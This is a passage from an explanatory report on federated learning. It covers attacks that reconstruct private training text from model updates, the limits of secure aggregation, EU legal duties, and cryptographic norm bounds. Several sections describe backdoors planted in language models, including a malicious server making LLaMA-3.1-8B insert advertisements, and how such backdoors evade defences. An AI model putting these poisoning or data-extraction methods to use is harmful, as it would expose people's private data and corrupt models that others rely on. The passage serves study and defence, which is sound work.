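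In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han wrote that people had long believed gradients were safe to share, and showed that an attacker could use them to recover images accurately to the pixel and text to the token. Pasquini and colleagues recount that Geiping and colleagues extended the attack in 2020 to ResNets, a widely used family of image-recognition networks, and to more realistic batch sizes and amounts of local training. Text remained harder to recover than images, because a slightly wrong token may be a different word, whereas small pixel errors leave an image recognisable.

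### Recovering sentences from an average

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker is the server and sees each client's update. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is instead an ordinary client that follows the protocol and sees only the successive versions of the shared model.

Under plain averaging, the difference between two versions of the model reveals the average update, and a client can subtract its own contribution. In the earlier example with updates of 4, −1 and 10, client C knows that the total is 13 and that it sent 10, so it can work out that the other two add up to 3.

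Shrikanth and colleagues recovered many of the other clients' sentences word for word, from averages where earlier methods had recovered no complete sentence. Their abstract gives a rate of up to 80.2% for averages with up to four times as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension (the number of values it uses internally to represent each token), but some of their individual tests within that range did better. The rate depended heavily on the model and the amount of text:

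| Model | Text | Sentences in the average | Tokens per sentence | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Film reviews | 128 (4 clients × 32) | 16 | 100 (78%) |
| Pythia-160M | Emails | 128 (4 clients × 32) | 16 | 123 (96%) |
| Pythia-160M | Medical papers | 128 (4 clients × 32) | 16 | 117 (91%) |
| Pythia-160M | Film reviews | 512 | 8 | 41–43% |
| Mistral-7B | Film reviews | 32 (4 clients × 8) | 8 | 7 (22%) |
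| GPT-2 | All three | 512 (8 clients × 64) | 16 | 0 |

Pythia-160M has 160 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The attack did poorly on Mistral-7B, the largest model in the table, which has about 7 billion. The attack relies on a design feature that Pythia shares with some other language models but that GPT-2 and Mistral-7B lack, so these results don't show that larger models are safer in general.

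The abstract also claims 100% precision, meaning that every sentence the attack reports as recovered was in the training data. This was true of the main tests with short sentences, but precision fell to 80% on emails of up to 64 tokens and to 67% at 96 tokens. On GPT-2, only 38 of the 57 sentences the attack reported were exact.

These results are good evidence that updates leak training data, and they suggest that a server reading individual updates would learn even more. In the smallest tests, which used 32 short sentences from four clients, Shrikanth and colleagues recovered 91–100% of the sentences from two Pythia models. A server that could read a single client's update from 32 such sentences would face a problem of about the same size, and would also know whose sentences they were.

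But the attacker in this study never saw an individual update, so secure aggregation would not have stopped the attack. The result supports the claim that updates leak, but it weakens the case for hiding them from the server.

### When recovery fails

How much text the attack recovers depends mostly on how much text is in the average. Shrikanth and colleagues tested averages of up to 4,096 sentences from 32 clients, and recovery fell towards zero as the averages grew. The attack would probably fail against a phone system that combines updates from hundreds or thousands of clients per round, but it might work against a group of five hospitals.

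Adding random noise to the gradients cut the number of sentences recovered from 100 to zero at every noise level tested, though noise has drawbacks, which a later section covers. Limiting the length of the gradients had no effect. The attack also failed when the server used FedAdam, an alternative to plain averaging that rescales the adjustment to each parameter. Shrikanth and colleagues warn that an attack designed for FedAdam might still succeed.

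Local training can also make inversion harder, because the steps between a client's first and last model stay hidden. According to *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2026), attacks that treat the update as a single step fit it less well as the client takes more steps.

Training for many local steps before sending an update does not reliably protect clients' data. *Lotto* (2024), which proposes a secure way of selecting clients, cites an attack that recovered high-quality images from a single ResNet-18 update after about 15,000 local steps. Shrikanth and colleagues found no change in recovery across 20 combinations of local steps and learning rates.

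These are all failures of particular attacks, and attacks improve. An operator that stores updates because nobody can invert them today risks having them inverted by later methods.

### A promise not to look

Even an operator with good intentions cannot vouch for everyone who may gain access to its server. In *Confidential Federated Computations*, Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), Google engineers writing about systems like their own, warn that a dishonest service provider might log or inspect messages before combining them. Their list of possible adversaries includes the data scientists who write the queries, the staff who run the platform and the company that owns the data centre. Some of these people could expose data by mistake, for example through a badly designed query.

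A promise gives even less protection against events outside the operator's control. An intruder who copies the stored updates is not bound by the promise, and a court can order the operator to hand them over. A new owner may decide to use the updates for another purpose. Data protection law may forbid some of these uses, but it does not make the updates unreadable.

The risk grows the longer the server stores updates, so it is greatest if the server keeps old ones to trace backdoors. An operator could instead check each update automatically and delete it within seconds. That would reduce the exposure considerably, but clients would still have to trust that the operator had deleted their updates.

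Hiding updates from the server can protect clients even though the operator often writes the training program that runs on their phones. A dishonest operator could have that program send the raw data, so clients still have to trust it, but they have more reason to trust the program than the server. Outsiders can examine a program that runs on their own phones and watch what it sends, whereas they normally cannot see what happens on the operator's server. A malicious program would also have to reach the phones before it could collect anything, while a copy of the stored updates would reveal past contributions immediately.

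The risk of breaches and insiders calls for a technical limit on who can read an update, but a program could still be allowed to inspect it. Eichner and colleagues want each device to be able to verify in advance which computations may use its data, with proof that nobody can secretly change that policy after the upload. A system with those properties could in principle allow an automatic check for backdoors while preventing employees from reading the updates.

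### Which harm can be undone

An operator can restore an earlier version of a shared model that an update has damaged, but nobody can make a diagnosis secret again once a phone's update has revealed it. For many applications, this difference is a persuasive reason to accept a greater risk of backdoors in exchange for privacy. A backdoor that makes a keyboard suggest an advertisement is a nuisance the operator can fix, while a leaked password or private message may do lasting harm.

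The comparison is less convincing when a model's mistakes have physical consequences. Suppose a backdoor makes a hospital's model overlook tumours in certain scans, or makes a car misread certain road signs. Restoring an earlier model prevents further mistakes, but it can't reverse a late diagnosis or a crash. In these cases the harm from a backdoor is irreversible, like the harm from a privacy leak, and the operator has to compare how likely and how severe each is.

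Rolling back also depends on someone noticing the backdoor. Accuracy tests often miss backdoors, so a poisoned model may be in use for months before anyone has a reason to replace it. By then, people may have copied the model or built other systems on it, and the operator may be unable to recall the copies. Hiding updates also makes the harm harder to reverse, because the server cannot remove a single client's contribution.

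Poisoning may also threaten privacy. *TIGER* (2026), a study of gradient inversion in language models, distinguishes servers that only observe from malicious servers that alter the shared model so that clients' updates leak more. A hostile client also alters the shared model when it sends a poisoned update, so it could try to make the model leak more about other people. It would have much less control than the server, because honest clients contribute to the same average. It is uncertain how much a client could achieve this way in a large federated system, but a defence that keeps out poisoned updates may also protect honest clients' data, so the choice may not be simply between privacy and security.

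### Why participants join

Privacy guarantees probably matter a great deal to competing institutions. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes pharmaceutical companies that trained a model together under secure aggregation. The server combined their updates without learning about their chemical data, and only the companies received the resulting model. The project concluded that secure aggregation and legal controls made the remaining risks acceptable without reducing model quality.

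One of those risks was that a malicious company could find out that some other member had trained on a particular sample. It could not tell which member, as long as they all took part in every round. This anonymity also depends on the number of members, because if only two companies took part, each would know that anything it had not contributed came from the other.

The project shows that competitors will work together with these protections in place, but not that they would have refused without them. Secure aggregation also made it harder for the companies to measure how much each had contributed to the model.

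The claim is more doubtful for phones. People may not know that their keyboard takes part in training, and if they don't, the guarantee can't have persuaded them. A moral version of the claim holds up better. If an operator has told people that it cannot see their updates, it should not start reading them, even if nobody would leave as a result. This is a reason to keep an existing promise, but it does little to settle what a new system should promise.

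### How much a sum hides

Adding updates together is supposed to protect each client in two ways. The other updates should blur the details of any one update, which Pasquini and colleagues call "privacy by aggregation", and nobody should be able to tell whose data a recovered detail came from, which they call "privacy by shuffling". The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues recovered sentences from small groups despite the blurring, but usually did not reveal whose they were.

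On average, the sum of the clients' updates reveals less about each update as more clients join, because each contributes some randomness of its own. *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) cites earlier work that measured this leak by *mutual information*, the average amount that the sum reveals about one client's update.

Some cases can be worse than the average, however. The same work gives an example in which two possible updates from one user can still be told apart after three other users' updates have been added. A rare word could have this effect. In some language models, the part of a client's update that corresponds to a word is zero if the client has not used that word. If only one client in a thousand has typed a certain surname, the other 999 add nothing to the entries for that surname, so their updates do not hide it.

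In *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) assessed secure aggregation by the standard of local differential privacy, treating the other clients' updates as noise that hides one client's update. In their test, the server knows that a client has submitted one of two possible updates and has to work out which one from the sum of a single round's updates. If only one of the two comes from data that includes a particular record, a correct answer reveals whether the client had that record. Finding this out is called *membership inference*.

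The protection was weak even in a single round. Ngo and colleagues explain that other clients' updates hide an update poorly when it has a very large number of entries, and a simplified calculation shows why.

Suppose there are 1,000 other clients, and every entry in their updates varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The noise in each entry of the sum has a standard deviation of √1,000, or about 32. The two possible updates differ by only 0.1 in each entry, so any single entry is nearly useless to the server. But the server can use all d entries at once. The two updates are 0.1 × √d apart, while the noise along the line between them still has a standard deviation of about 32.

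| Entries in the update | Distance between the two possible updates | Noise along that line | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 32 | 56% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 32 | 94% |
| 10,000,000 | 316 | 32 | over 99.9% |

A server that guessed at random would be right half the time. Keeping the server's success rate constant as models grow would require the number of clients to grow in proportion to the number of parameters, which is impractical for a model with billions of them. The entries of real updates are not independent, so the exact percentages don't carry over to real systems.

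The test also favours the server, which knows both possible updates in advance. Formal definitions of privacy make this assumption on purpose, so that a guarantee holds whatever the attacker already knows. An operator with no idea what a client has typed could not run the test. The result shows that secure aggregation alone cannot support a promise that nobody will learn whether a given record was in the data. It doesn't show that servers can read people's messages out of large sums, so it is compatible with the failure of sentence recovery in large groups.

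Clients that take part in many rounds, such as hospitals, may be more exposed than phones that take part once. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) reports that an adversary who only observes the training can infer information about individual clients despite secure aggregation, by combining observations from many rounds.

Ngo and colleagues conclude that federated learning needs further protection, such as added noise. Hiding the updates from the server would still be useful if noise were added, because distributed differential privacy depends on the updates being hidden.

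### When the server breaks the protocol

The attacks on sums described so far assume a server that follows the rules. Pasquini and colleagues found that a malicious server could get around secure aggregation and recover a chosen client's update, however many other clients took part. Their attack works even if the cryptography is perfect. Secure aggregation guarantees that the server learns only the sum of the clients' inputs, but the clients calculate those inputs from a model that the server sent them. A malicious server can use that model to make the sum reveal more than it should.

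The main remedy is for clients to make sure they have all received the same model. They could exchange signed fingerprints of it before sending their updates, which may add a round of communication. Alternatively, each client could make its masks depend on the model it received, which adds no rounds. If two honest clients received different models, their masks would not cancel, and the server would get a meaningless total.

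Both methods need a trustworthy registry of client identities. Pasquini and colleagues also concede that a server could still send the same malicious model to everyone. They consider it an open problem to find an efficient solution without a registry, or a solution for systems in which clients work on different versions of the model at different times.

Eichner and colleagues add that a malicious server which simulates all the other clients in a round can read the one real client's data from the sum. Noise that the server is supposed to add does not prevent this, because a malicious server can leave it out.

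Secure aggregation is still useful despite these weaknesses. Without it, anyone with access to the server can read individual updates without clients being able to detect it. Secure aggregation forces the attacker to interfere with the training, and *TIGER* notes that clients who can audit the model or the protocol may catch this. An intruder who steals records of past honest rounds also gets only sums, because later misconduct cannot change what the server received. Secure aggregation therefore helps most where the operator is basically honest and the main danger is a breach or a curious employee.

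### The server as a source of backdoors

The case for inspection assumes that the server is defending the model against clients who may be malicious. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied a server that was itself the attacker. They found that it could plant a backdoor in the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B that made the model insert advertisements into 98–100% of targeted answers, even when the server saw only the sums of updates from four or six clients.

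A dishonest server can corrupt the model without the clients' updates. In a comparison, the server used only invented training examples, and the backdoor still worked 93% of the time. But the model's ordinary answers fell from an average of 7.7 to 4.7 out of 10, as rated by another language model, so users would probably have noticed that something was wrong. Information from the updates mainly helped the server keep the ordinary answers good. Zhu, Dai and colleagues concede that a dishonest server often has simpler options, such as editing the model directly or changing the instructions the model receives when people use it.

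Secure aggregation gives clients' data some protection, but it does not stop the server from changing the model after adding up the updates. Letting the server inspect individual updates protects the model only if the server is honest. A dishonest server can ignore what it finds or plant a backdoor of its own, so giving it access exposes private data without making the model more secure.

If the server is honest, letting it inspect updates may catch some hostile clients, and the clients lose little privacy as long as nobody breaks in and the operator's policy stays the same. Whether to hide updates therefore depends partly on whether the server or the clients are more likely to misbehave, which differs between systems. Hospitals that hire an outside cloud company may trust one another more than they trust the company. A phone maker with millions of anonymous clients has more reason to worry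 about the clients, although they may still have reason to distrust it.

If the server may be the attacker, the clients have to do some of the checking. Zhu, Dai and colleagues tried two simple defences, one of which compared the last change to the model with earlier changes. The change that introduced the backdoor was 2.4 to 2.9 times as large as the average, which would have raised an alarm, but they warn that a server expecting this check could keep its change small.

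In the other defence, each client trained the finished model a little further on its own clean data before using it. The backdoor worked 95% of the time before this extra training, 80% after 20 steps with five examples each, and 8% after 100 steps. The 100 steps needed only 500 examples, which a hospital could easily supply. However, the defence was tested on only one medical dataset, and against a server that had not prepared for it.

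## What the law asks of an operator

In the European Union, an operator may be legally required both to protect updates and to protect the model from poisoning. The first duty comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data. The second comes from the AI Act, which sets requirements for AI systems that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. The AI Act leaves the GDPR's rules in force, so complying with one law does not excuse breaching the other.

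Neither law mentions secure aggregation or specifies whether a server may read individual updates. Both require measures appropriate to the risk and leave the operator to work out what those are.

### The privacy duties

Most GDPR duties fall on the *controller*, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A *processor* handles the data on a controller's behalf.

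Article 5 requires personal data to be "limited to what is necessary" for the purpose, a principle called data minimisation. To average the updates, the server needs only their sum, so collecting each one separately is hard to defend. If the operator's stated purpose includes catching backdoors, it can argue that it needs the individual updates. But Article 5 also requires the operator, as controller, to demonstrate compliance, so it would need evidence that inspection works and that nothing less intrusive would work as well.

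Article 25 requires data protection by design. The controller must build the data protection principles into the system from the start, taking into account the state of the art, the cost and the risks. Hiding updates is an obvious way to do this, but the article doesn't require it.

Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, including the confidentiality, integrity and resilience of the systems that process personal data. Masking updates helps protect confidentiality. An operator could argue that inspecting updates supports integrity and resilience, but this argument is weaker because the article concerns the security of personal data, and a backdoor can make a model misread scans without altering or exposing any patient's record.

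### Whether an update is personal data

These duties apply only to personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. In *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, and the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) warn controllers not to assume that updates are anonymous. They tell controllers to decide case by case whether updates are personal data, by asking whether anyone could extract information about an individual from what the clients send.

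The AEPD and EDPS expected reconstruction to be complicated and to work for only a fraction of the training data. A year later, Shrikanth and colleagues showed, using sentences from small groups of clients, that this fraction can be large.

A phone's update usually concerns one person, and the server may know whose phone sent it. A hospital's update combines the data of many patients, so it is less obvious whether it counts as personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, gives the most detailed guidance on such cases. Under its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), aggregate data can relate to a person if some technique could extract information about that person from it. Such techniques tend to work less well on averages than on individual records, though this depends on how much data goes into the average.

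A technique that identifies only one person in a large dataset can be enough to make the data personal, but it has to single out that person with sufficient confidence. A recovered sentence containing a name and a diagnosis would meet this standard, while one that could have come from anyone might not. Data can count as anonymous if the chance of identification is "insignificant in reality", even if it is not zero.

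An operator can't make readable updates anonymous by promising not to study them. In its guidelines on anonymisation, the EDPB cautions against relying on a lack of motivation to identify people, and includes dishonest employees and cybercriminals among those whose ability to do so may matter. It also distinguishes a ban in a contract from a ban in law, because the parties can change or ignore a contract. The guidelines are still a draft, and the public consultation ends on October 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

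### Whether masking changes the legal status

A masked update looks random to the server but not to the client that made it. In September 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on a comparable situation in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte in *pseudonymised* form, meaning Deloitte could not tell who wrote them without additional information.

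According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the case, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone, because a recipient may have no realistic way to identify the people concerned. But the SRB still had to tell people that Deloitte would receive their comments, because that duty depended on whether the SRB could identify them when it collected the comments, not on whether Deloitte could later. The case concerned the data protection law for EU institutions, but Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) says the findings apply equally to the GDPR, which defines personal data in essentially the same way.

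In many federated systems, a server that receives only masked updates may still be handling personal data under the EDPB draft, because a processor has to judge the data from the controller's point of view. If ten hospitals hire a cloud company to add up their updates, and those updates are personal data for the hospitals, they are personal data for the company too, however good the masking is.

A recipient that acts independently can judge the data from its own point of view. The EDPB's example is a research institute that receives excerpts from patient records, decides for itself how to use them and never returns them to the hospital. A federated server fits this example poorly because it sends a combined model back to the hospitals after every round.

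Even the operator of an independent server would have to consider what it could learn with other parties' help. Under secure aggregation, the server could remove the masks if enough clients colluded with it, so the legal status of a masked update may depend on how likely such collusion is. The EDPB takes a similar view of encryption. Encryption can support anonymisation by limiting access, but it differs from anonymisation because it is meant to be reversible.

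A phone maker that never receives anyone's raw data may still have duties as a controller. The guidelines cite an earlier ruling that a party can be a joint controller without access to the data if it helps decide the purposes and means of processing. Masking can therefore be a good security measure without exempting the operator from the GDPR.

The finished model needs a separate assessment. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, as quoted in Varytimidou's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*, states that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". According to Privacy Laws & Business's *EDPB issues Opinion on use of personal data in AI models*, a model is anonymous if people are very unlikely to be able to use it to identify individuals in the training data or extract their data. The AEPD and EDPS also want controllers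 to assess the local models that clients send. The EDPB's Opinion does not settle whether to hide these local models from the server. It excludes data protection by design and impact assessments from its scope, as A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* points out.

The definition of personal data has not changed since the SRB judgment, although the European Commission proposed a change in November 2025. Under the proposal, as Mondaq's *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation* describes it, information would not count as personal data for an organisation that had no reasonably likely means of identifying the person. The EDPB and the EDPS objected that the proposal misrepresented the judgment, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*.

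The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on October 21, 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that this position would keep the current definition of personal data and add an Article 25a on when pseudonymised data is personal. The position is not yet law. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

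### The duty to guard against poisoning

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, this includes measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks. The article lists data and model poisoning, which inspecting updates is meant to catch, along with the attacks on confidentiality that are the reason for hiding them.

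The AI Act uses "model poisoning" more narrowly than researchers do, to mean tampering with pre-trained components used in training, such as a model that a developer downloads and adapts. A manipulated federated update does not clearly fit this definition. But Article 15 also requires resilience against unauthorised outsiders who exploit a weakness to change how the system performs. That would cover an intruder who takes over a hospital's computer, but perhaps not a member hospital that manipulates its own updates.

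The article requires measures against attacks but does not require anyone to read updates. An operator might argue that limiting the size of updates, or testing the finished model, is enough. It would need to show that these measures are appropriate to the risk, just as it would have to justify inspecting updates under the GDPR.

These requirements do not apply yet because they were postponed by the AI part of the "Omnibus", a package of changes meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. EU lawmakers adopted that part on June 29, 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, while the proposed GDPR changes are still under negotiation. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives two new dates. The requirements will apply from December 2, 2027, to systems that are high-risk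 because of their use, such as those that select job applicants, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products subject to EU safety laws, which would normally include a medical device that looks for tumours.

An ordinary phone keyboard is not a high-risk system, so Article 15 would not apply to it. Its operator may still have good reasons to look for backdoors, but can't cite this article to justify reading people's updates.

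### What regulators recommend

The AEPD and EDPS recommend both inspecting updates and hiding them, but do not discuss how the two conflict. To counter data poisoning, they suggest "analysing the local model updates received from devices for statistical anomalies". For confidentiality, they then suggest secure aggregation, which would hide those same updates. They also list trusted hardware and differential privacy, and warn that no privacy technology is a "silver bullet".

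Their advice on data quality contains the same conflict. One suggested method is to test whether a local model improves the central one, which requires access to that local model. Another is for the server to ask for statistics about each client's data. This would still be possible with masked updates, but a dishonest client could report false statistics. An operator can't treat either recommendation as official approval, because the document states that it is not a policy position of the EDPS.

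British guidance leans towards adding protection when an operator finds a risk that federated learning does not address. In *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), published on a UK government blog, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit tells operators that in this case "you should combine federated learning with other PETs" (privacy-enhancing technologies). The unit adds that this helps to meet the duty of data protection by design. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, has its own guidance on PETs.

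Operators can follow some of this advice without hiding updates from the server. One of the technologies it lists is TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic. It stops outsiders from reading an update on its way to the server, but the server can read it on arrival. Operators should also consider their aims and the maturity, scalability and cost of each technology, which leaves them considerable room to choose.

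In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers voluntary guidance in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a catalogue of attacks and defences. It describes aggregation rules that try to identify and exclude malicious updates, but warns that determined attackers can get past them. It also says that organisations will often have to trade one desirable property of an AI system against another and set their own priorities. This is more candid than the European report, but it doesn't tell an operator which property to put first.

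### How a hospital consortium could justify its choice

Suppose ten hospitals want to train a model that finds tumours in scans, and hire a cloud company to run the server. The hospitals decide the purpose together, so they are joint controllers and the company is their processor. Because they use health data on a large scale, Article 35 of the GDPR requires them to carry out a *data protection impact assessment* before they start. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures to reduce those risks.

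The hospitals could put forward a reasonable case for either choice:

| Part of the assessment | The server inspects updates | The server sees only sums |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Average the updates and catch poisoned ones | Average the updates |
| Why it is necessary | Less intrusive checks miss too many attacks | The server does not need individual updates |
| Main remaining risk | A breach or an employee exposes an update | A backdoor survives, and nobody can trace it |
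| Measures | Automatic checks, prompt deletion, few people with access | Size limits, tests of the model, further training on clean data |

A good published score for a detector would not be enough for the hospitals to justify inspection, because in the benchmark by Dao and colleagues the same detectors did well on one dataset and badly on another. The hospitals could run a trial on public scans, planting several backdoors themselves and comparing inspection with other checks. If inspection caught little that the other checks missed, they would have trouble arguing that it is necessary.

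Keeping the updates for months to trace an attacker later would require a separate justification. The hospitals could set a short retention period and encrypt the archive so that several of them must act together to open it, which would prevent the cloud company from opening it without them. They would also have to decide in advance what evidence would justify opening it.

To justify hiding the updates, the hospitals would first have to show that sums over a group as small as ten are safe enough. The best evidence of leakage from small groups concerns text, so scans might not leak as much, but the hospitals can't assume that the sum protects patients. They could test known reconstruction attacks on their own model and add noise if the attacks recovered patients' data.

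They would also need a plan for finding a backdoor without knowing who sent it. They could reserve some carefully checked scans for testing, keep earlier versions of the model, and agree on when to stop using the current one. A contract could allow them to audit or expel a member.

An assessment of training alone might understate the danger of a backdoor. The patients whose scans train the model bear most of the privacy risk, but a missed tumour would harm a later patient, who may not be one of them. The hospitals should therefore assess training and medical use together. Otherwise one team could approve masking because it protects the patients in the training data, and another could approve the model without knowing that nobody could inspect the updates.

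If the risk to people remained high despite the planned measures, Article 36 would require the hospitals to consult their data protection authority before starting. Otherwise, they could decide for themselves, but would have to review the assessment when the risk changed. A new attack that recovered scans from sums of ten updates would be a reason to review it, as would a practical way to check updates without letting the cloud company read them.

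## Limiting the size of updates the server cannot see

A server can limit each client's influence on the model without reading any updates, provided it can be sure that none exceeds a maximum length. This limit, called a norm bound, restricts how far an update can move the model in one round, whether the update inserts a backdoor or teaches the model a regional dialect.

### How a bound limits influence

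Suppose 100 clients take part in a round, the server's learning rate is 1, and no update may be longer than 1. The server divides the sum of the updates by 100, so one client can move the model by at most 0.01. Without the limit on length, a hostile client could multiply an update of length 1 by 100. The server's division would cancel the multiplication, and the model would move by 1, as far as if all 100 clients had sent the original update.

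If B is the bound on the size of each update, k hostile clients among m can move the average by at most k × B / m in one round. These changes can add up over many rounds. A hostile client that moves the model by 0.01 per round could move it by 1 over 100 consecutive rounds if the other clients' updates never reverse the change.

A server that can read the updates enforces the bound by *clipping* them:

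clipped update = Δ / max(1, length of Δ / B)

Clipping shrinks any update longer than B to length B without changing its direction, and leaves shorter updates unchanged. With B = 6, it would cut client D's update in the earlier table of five clients from (9, 12) to (3.6, 4.8). E's update of (4, −3) has length 5, so it would pass unchanged even though it points away from the others. Clipping is fairer than a filter that discards E's update if E is a dialect speaker, but it also lets the update through if E is an attacker.

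Length is commonly measured in two ways. The *L2 norm* is the ordinary length used so far, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The *L∞ norm* is the size of the largest entry, so (3, 4) has an L2 norm of 5 and an L∞ norm of 4. A limit on the L∞ norm is easier to check because each entry can be checked separately, but it restricts the whole update less tightly. In a model with 262,144 parameters, a limit of 0.01 per entry allows an L2 norm of up to 0.01 × √262,144, or about 5.1.

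### The dispute over whether bounds work

Bagdasaryan and colleagues were sceptical in 2018, because the bounds and noise that stopped their backdoor also made the model much less accurate at its main task. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues were more hopeful in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019). They trained a model to read handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round, and the backdoor made it read certain writers' sevens as ones. One attacker took part in every round and knew the bound.

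Sun and colleagues found that most honest updates had a length below 2. Limiting updates to a length of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy on other digits. A limit of 5 did not stop it, but adding slight noise to the model helped. The attack was less successful when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious. Unlike earlier studies, theirs let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the inputs under attack, and these clients could partly repair the damage.

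In *Attack of the Tails* (2020), Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues found that backdoors aimed at rare inputs could get past norm bounds when only 0.5–1% of clients were malicious. Norm bounds also worked less well on text than on digits. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro repeated the test on Reddit comments, and three backdoors still worked 60–70% of the time under a bound of 10. On tweets, a bound of 15 reduced the backdoor's success rate to about 43%. These bounds may have been too loose, since a suitable value depends on the model and the data.

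Lycklama and colleagues later compared common and rare inputs and found that each side had been right about the inputs it studied. They also built RoFL, a system that enforces a limit on the size of masked updates. Sun and colleagues had left this enforcement as an open problem.

### Proving the size of a hidden update

A server that receives only masked updates cannot clip them. It can ask clients to clip their own updates, but a hostile client can ignore the request. RoFL therefore requires each client to prove that its hidden update is within the size limit.

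The client first rounds each entry of its update to a small whole number, which takes up 8 bits in most of the tests. It then sends a *commitment* to each number. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: the server cannot see the number inside, and the client cannot change it later. For an entry w and a mask r, the commitment has two parts:

g^w × h^r and g^r

Here g and h are public elements of a mathematical group in which an unknown exponent is practically impossible to find unless it is small. Multiplying commitments adds their exponents, so the server can still compute a sum.

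In the earlier example, clients A, B and C hold 4, −1 and 10, and their masks add up to 4, −2 and −2 respectively. When the server multiplies the first parts of their commitments, it gets g^(4 − 1 + 10) · h^(4 − 2 − 2) = g^13. It can find the 13 by searching, because the total is fairly small. It can't do this with a single client's commitment, which still contains an unknown mask.

Each client also sends a *range proof*, a zero-knowledge proof that the number in the envelope lies within the limits. RoFL uses a compact kind called Bulletproofs. Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, use a method that is easier to follow with small numbers. It relies on the fact that every whole number from zero upwards is the sum of four squares, while no negative number is. To show that x lies between −B and B, a client needs four whole numbers whose squares add up to B² − x². With a bound of 5:

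| Client | x | 25 − x² | As four squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9 | 3² + 0² + 0² + 0² |
| B | −1 | 24 | 4² + 2² + 2² + 0² |
| C | 10 | −75 | Impossible |

A and B commit to their four numbers and prove that the equation holds without revealing any of them. C has no such numbers, so it cannot produce a valid proof.

Modular arithmetic makes another safeguard necessary. If counting starts again at 100, as in the earlier example, −75 becomes 25, which is 5², so C could still pass. Clients therefore also have to prove that their numbers are too small for the squares to wrap round. In Armadillo, counting starts again only after a 253-bit number, so honest clients can easily meet this requirement.

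A bound on the L2 norm limits the update as a whole, so checking each entry separately is not enough. In RoFL, the client also commits to the square of every entry, proves that the squares are correct, and proves that their sum is below B². The client must still provide a range proof for each entry, again to rule out wrapping.

The server checks the proofs. If one fails, it discards that client's input and flags the client as corrupt. C's best remaining option is to send 5. The total is then 8 and the average about 2.7, compared with 4.3 without a bound and 1.5 without C. The bound more than halves C's effect on the average but does not remove it.

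A hostile client could also spoil the sum by using one mask in its commitment and giving the other clients shares of a different one. The server can detect this using the second part of the commitment, g^r, but it then has to abandon the round and try again with other clients.

Checking every entry takes a lot of computation, so when the bound is on the L∞ norm, RoFL can check a random sample instead. The server picks the sample after the clients have committed to their updates, so they cannot change them. If 0.5% of an update's entries break the limit, a random sample of 3,700 will miss all of them less than once in 100 million times. In tests by Lycklama and colleagues, attacks that relied on oversized entries failed when at most 2% of entries exceeded the limit, so 0.5% is a cautious assumption. Sampling does not work for the L2 norm, because a single unchecked entry could make the sum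 of squares wrap round.

### Choosing a bound and trusting the server

A bound that is too loose lets backdoors through, while one that is too tight slows training because honest clients have to shrink their updates. Honest updates get smaller as the model improves, so a bound that suited the first rounds becomes too loose later.

RoFL can set the bound at 1.5 times the median length that clients report. Suppose four honest clients report lengths of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and a liar reports 1,000. The mean is about 201, but the median is 1.0, so the bound is 1.5. The median tolerates lies from up to half of the clients, and clients don't have to prove their reported lengths. The server does learn each client's length, which Lycklama and colleagues think affects privacy only marginally. The server could instead estimate a bound from public training data, or use a cryptographic protocol that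 finds an approximate median privately.

RoFL protects the model only if the server is at least honest-but-curious, because the server sets the bound and checks the proofs. It also needs a trustworthy system for confirming clients' cryptographic keys. Lycklama and colleagues claim a stronger guarantee for privacy, under which even a malicious server that colludes with some of the clients should learn only the sum of the updates and that each one respects the bound.

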